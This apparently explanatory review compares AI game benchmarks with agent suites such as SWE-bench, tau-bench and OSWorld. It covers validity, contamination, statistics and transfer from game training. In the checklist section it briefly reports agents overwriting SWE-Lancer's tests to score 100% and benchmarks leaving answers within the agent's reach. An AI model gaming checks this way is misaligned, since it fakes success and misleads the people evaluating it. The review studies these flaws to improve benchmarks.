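|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTSGameBench | Map under fog, enemy plans | Yes | 30 seconds to a full match | Game engine | People using the agent's interface | Many long matches | Low |
| GameWorld | Whatever is off the screen | In some games | Up to 100 actions | Game's internal variables | Two players | Model calls with screenshots | Low |
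| SWE-bench Verified | Code the agent hasn't opened, the tests | No | Minutes to hours for an engineer | Unit tests | Time estimates only | Model calls | High for small repairs |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code the agent hasn't opened | No | One code change | Whether a maintainer would merge it | Maintainers' standards | Judging quality | Very high |
| Terminal-Bench | Files and system settings | No | Minutes to many hours | Tests on the final system | Time estimates only | A separate machine image per task | High |
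| OSWorld | Closed windows and files | No | Tens of steps | Final state of the computer | About 72% | A virtual machine per task | Fairly high |
| WebArena | Pages the agent hasn't visited | No | Tens of steps | Answers and site state | About 78% | Hosting the sites | Fairly high |
| tau-bench | The customer's wishes, the records | No, though the customer can be difficult | One conversation | Final database, text of replies | None | A second model as customer | High for routine service |
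| AgentBench | Varies | In the card game | About 5 to 50 turns | Varies | None overall | Running eight environments | Mixed |
| METR's measure | Files, causes of faults | Rarely | Seconds to many hours | Mostly automatic scoring | Timed experts | Paying the experts | High for self-contained technical work |

GameWorld's human baseline is thin. Luo and colleagues list only two reference players for its 170 tasks.

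Long games can be expensive to run. *PACE* (2026) estimates that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $600 for all 500 tasks. GPT-5's key-by-key games of NetHack cost about $50 each, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

### Hidden files and hidden enemies

In every suite in the table, the agent starts without some of the information it needs. A SWE-bench agent has to open files to find the faulty line, and the answer to a WebArena question may be three links away. A tau-bench customer may need a flight that leaves before noon but not say so until the agent asks.

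*OpenGameEval* (2026) tests software development inside a game engine. The strongest of 13 models failed 48% of the core tasks. Here too, runs were more likely to succeed when the agent investigated what the task required before acting.

In software work, unlike in fog of war, an agent can usually look again at no risk. A file has the same contents each time the agent opens it, and no enemy advances in the meantime. The equivalent in the two-lane game would be free reports that were always correct, so any agent that listened once would win. With noisy reports and a limit on listening, even a perfect agent sometimes guards the wrong lane. A high score in software work can show that a model finds information, but it is weak evidence about how the model chooses when important facts stay hidden.

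Looking at information uses tokens and steps, and a model may forget what it read. tau-bench is closer to a game because a mistaken cancellation may be irreversible, but the agent can normally check the booking or ask the customer again before it acts.

### lmgame-Bench

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to connect game scores with other abilities. They tested 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 on six games: Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney.

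The harness has two main aids, which researchers can switch on separately. In the grid games, a perception module reads the board from the game's software and gives the model a table of objects and coordinates. A memory module supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. These are average scores over three runs:

| Model and game | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
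| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini, 2048 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, both models' gains came from the perception aid, so their low scores without it are weak evidence about their planning. In 2048, GPT-4o's gain came from the memory aid, but even with both aids it scored hardly better than random moves, which average 100.4 on this scale with a standard deviation of 7.8.

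Across all the games, 60% of the results without aids beat random play, compared with 86.7% of those with aids. Some of the improvement comes from OpenAI's o3, which writes the lessons in the memory module and describes the scene in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. Because o3 is also one of the 13 models tested, and among the top two, the other models' scores partly reflect the reasoning of a model they are being compared with.

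The paper's first version, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), describes two main contamination checks. In one, models had to put ten shuffled frames from the first Super Mario level back in order. The best model placed about 31% of the frames correctly, against 9% by chance, and accuracy on this task was not significantly related to game rank. With six models, however, the check could have detected only a very strong relationship.

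For Ace Attorney, the researchers asked models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations, then compared these with the real script. Models that matched the script more closely also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77 across 11 models. The researchers then replaced the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to explain their reasoning. For the six models they retested, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62. That is still sizeable, although the paper says the correlation disappeared. It isn't statistically significant because six models are too few, so the changes probably reduced the benefit of memorisation without removing it.

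### How well game scores track other scores

Hu and colleagues ranked eight models on each game and on 20 other benchmarks, then compared the rankings. Sokoban rankings correlated with those on mathematics and coding benchmarks, and Ace Attorney rankings with those on language benchmarks. They left out Super Mario because its scores varied too much between runs. None of the 20 benchmarks is among the agent suites in the table above, so the study doesn't show whether game scores predict performance on agent tasks.

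Eight models are also very few. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ models is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With eight models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.96. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same company tend to be similar.

A second analysis in the 2025 version predicts each game's ranking from rankings in five categories, such as mathematics and coding. With five weights and an offset fitted to only eight models, an unrestricted formula would explain about 71% of the variation even in random data. The analysis rules out negative weights, which lowers that figure, but the results still depend heavily on which categories are included. In one version, mathematics and coding have the largest weights for Tetris. Replacing the language and physics categories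 with puzzles and knowledge, respectively, reduces the weight on mathematics from 1.98 to almost zero and gives puzzles the largest weight. The results are therefore too unstable to show which abilities Tetris requires.

A larger study is Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Real-Bench*. They gave 25 models 1,000 questions about pictures of toy games and 400 about real scenes, matched by the reasoning required. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.935, with an interval from about 0.86 to 0.97. Many of the models were small, though, and a test that separates small models from large ones will correlate with almost any other such test. Among the four strongest, the order changes:

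| Model | Toy games | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.8% | 58.2% |

These are averages over the four abilities tested, calculated from the published scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-point lead in the games disappears in real scenes. The questions are static, so the study measures visual reasoning, not how an agent acts over many steps.

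*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play 100 short games based on popular apps. The models' ranking correlated at 0.94 with a general index of ability. But the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant, so much of that ranking could be due to chance.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that planning is what games and work have in common, because better models tend to do better at nearly everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and found that one general factor accounted for 90% of the variance. *PACE* uses selected questions from cheaper tests that don't involve agents to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, to within four percentage points on average.

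To check for this, a researcher can remove the part of the correlation that general ability explains. If $r_{gw}$ is the correlation between games and work, and $r_{gf}$ and $r_{wf}$ are their correlations with a general score, what remains is

$$\frac{r_{gw}-r_{gf}r_{wf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gf}^2)(1-r_{wf}^2)}}$$

If game scores and work performance correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.9 with a general ability score, their partial correlation after controlling for general ability is about −0.05. The game would then add almost nothing to a prediction based on the general score. A useful study would calculate this partial correlation across several dozen models and include both games with fog of war and agent suites.

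### What carries over from training on games

Training experiments can give stronger evidence than correlations because researchers choose what a model practises. The 2025 version of *lmgame-Bench* describes training Qwen2.5-7B on a small Sokoban puzzle with one box, and separately on a simplified Tetris. The final paper's abstract no longer mentions these experiments.

Practising Sokoban appeared to help the model with WebShop, the simulated online shop, and with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. The results depend heavily on whether the prompt told the model to write out its thoughts before acting. In this table, the trained model was tested in the same format it had practised in.

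| Test | Untrained, with thoughts | Trained, with thoughts | Untrained, without | Trained, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size | 11.3% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0% | 17.6% | 1.6% | 34.4% |
| Blocksworld in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% | 34.0% | 44.9% |
| Blocksworld as a drawn grid | 9.0% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 37.9% | 43.8% |

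Training on a puzzle raised WebShop success from 7.0% to 19.1% when the model wrote out its thoughts, but the untrained model reached 37.9% without them. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to cope with an unhelpful format rather than from skill carrying over from the puzzle to shopping. Without written thoughts, training added only 5.9 points, which could be chance on 256 tasks.

Hu, Huo and colleagues raise this objection themselves in *Lmgame Bench*, the slides for their conference talk. They answer that the trained model beat the untrained one in either format on the drawn version of Blocksworld. That is a fair answer, and the objection doesn't easily account for the gain in Tetris either. But when sentences described the same blocks and the model wrote out its thoughts, training didn't help at all. The model may have carried over skill at reading grids rather than at planning.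 Training on either game also failed to improve its results in mathematics or database queries.

Other studies find that transfer is uneven. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The larger model gained between 15 and 65 points in the environment it was trained in, but its average change in the other four was between −3 and +7. Training in TextCraft, a game about crafting Minecraft items, raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3, but training in the grid world BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. Training in WebShop raised its BabyAI score from 67 to 79, so games are not a special source of transferable skills.

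The best result for games comes from Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Training on Sokoban carried over to SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, better than training on household tasks did, although household tasks look much more like laboratory work. They attribute this to Sokoban's longer plans and to the amount of information in each observation. The study used only four environments, so many other differences between them could explain the pattern. However, the researchers tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations during training, and this improved results in unfamiliar environments.

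### General planning or skill at games

Ying and colleagues argue that people design games to practise skills they need elsewhere, so an agent that could learn any human game as quickly as a person would need a broad set of abilities. This is plausible for the set of all possible games, but a benchmark contains only a few. Their results fit the idea that games draw on planning, since models scored lowest on games that annotators had rated as demanding in memory, planning or learning how the game works, but those games may also have been harder in other ways. The Sokoban and SciWorld result is better evidence because the researchers changed what the model practised and saw an effect in a very different setting.

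The argument that games measure only skill at games is that success in them often doesn't carry over to other tasks. Training on BabyAI made a model worse at shopping tasks, and Orak's fine-tuned models improved mostly by learning to produce valid actions. A model's results can also differ from one game to another, as Gemini 3.5 Flash's contrasting results in chess and poker show.

The second case is stronger for any single game. A good Sokoban score is evidence of skill at Sokoban and of general ability, but only weak evidence that a model can plan in other kinds of work. That last claim is more convincing if the model does well in several games that look different but require similar plans, and if the result holds after controlling for general ability.

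### Judging both kinds by the same checks

Tests based on real work have faults of their own. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the checker records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks the paper examines, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

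In tau-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct outcome was an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Games have much the same problems:

| Check | Fault in another suite | Fault in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Does a trivial agent do well? | Doing nothing scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks | Doing nothing was the best policy in Atari Tennis |
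| Can an agent satisfy the checker without doing the task? | Agents could overwrite SWE-Lancer's tests and score 100% | A hallucinating NetHack agent "found" the Oracle |
| Is the answer out of reach? | SWE-Lancer left its test files on the agent's machine | CausalGame revealed the scenario's name |
| Does the environment stay the same? | Website changes broke 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks | A fixed copy avoids this, but the agent can memorise it |

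Games can more easily meet the checklist's recommendation to supply an automatic solver, because a search program can often prove that a level is winnable. Their outcomes are also usually clearer, since the software tracks the exact state. Their weakness is task validity, because an agent may win by a shortcut that requires none of the intended ability.

The review by Bean and colleagues is more useful for judging what a score means. It recommends defining the ability being tested, isolating it from others, choosing representative tasks and analysing errors. SWE-bench Verified avoids part of this difficulty if its scores are taken to show only that a model can repair bugs like the ones in the test, but its tasks come from a dozen Python projects and don't represent all programming. Game benchmarks are usually presented as measuring something beyond the game, so they need more evidence. Statistical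 analysis is often missing from both kinds of benchmark. Only about 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after people had screened its tasks. In February 2026, the company said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

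Earlier work had found that some tests were too lenient. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews research in which stronger tests changed roughly 25% to 41% of leaderboard rankings on two versions of SWE-bench. Another study it covers removed leaked solutions and weakly tested successes from one agent's results on the original benchmark, and the success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4%. Lenient tests and memorised solutions raise scores, the opposite effect of tests that reject correct work.

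FrontierCode 2.0 sets a higher standard, since a maintainer may reject code that passes every test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison, so the suite still has plenty of room to distinguish between models. Its tasks can also leak into training data.

Games also stop distinguishing between strong agents once scores approach the maximum, as the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores with provider adapters show. One remedy is to measure how fast an agent finishes. In *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, so a test of completion would have rated them equal. Claude Opus 5 took about 45 minutes of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol took 79 and Grok 4.6 took 133. The human record is about 11 minutes. A world record is a demanding baseline because players have spent years refining the route,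 but it leaves room for improvement long after every model can finish.

### Choosing a suite

A score is most useful when the test closely resembles the situation in which the agent will be used. Someone choosing an agent to repair software should start with coding tests, even if a strategy game seems to require more planning. But tests that let the agent reopen every file reveal little about how it acts on information that is incomplete and going out of date.

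| Question | Where to start | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Would a maintainer accept this model's code? | FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether the projects resemble one's own |
| How did models from 2024 and 2025 compare on bug repair? | SWE-bench Verified | Leaked problems and faulty tests |
| Can it run technical jobs from a command line? | Terminal-Bench | Time limits and the harness |
| Can it use ordinary desktop software? | OSWorld | Whether all the tasks still work |
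| Can it find and change things on websites? | WebArena | Whether the checker accepts vague or empty answers |
| Can it serve customers under fixed rules? | tau-bench | The score of an agent that does nothing |
| How long a technical task can it complete? | METR's measure | Whether the real work is as self-contained |
| In which kinds of environment is it weak? | AgentBench | The separate scores, not just the average |
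| Can it scout, remember and act under uncertainty? | A game with fog | Results with the fog off and the memory removed |
| Can it cope with an opponent that adapts? | Poker or a strategy game | Results against several different opponents |
| Can it work out unfamiliar rules? | ARC-AGI-3's private games | What the harness remembers for it |
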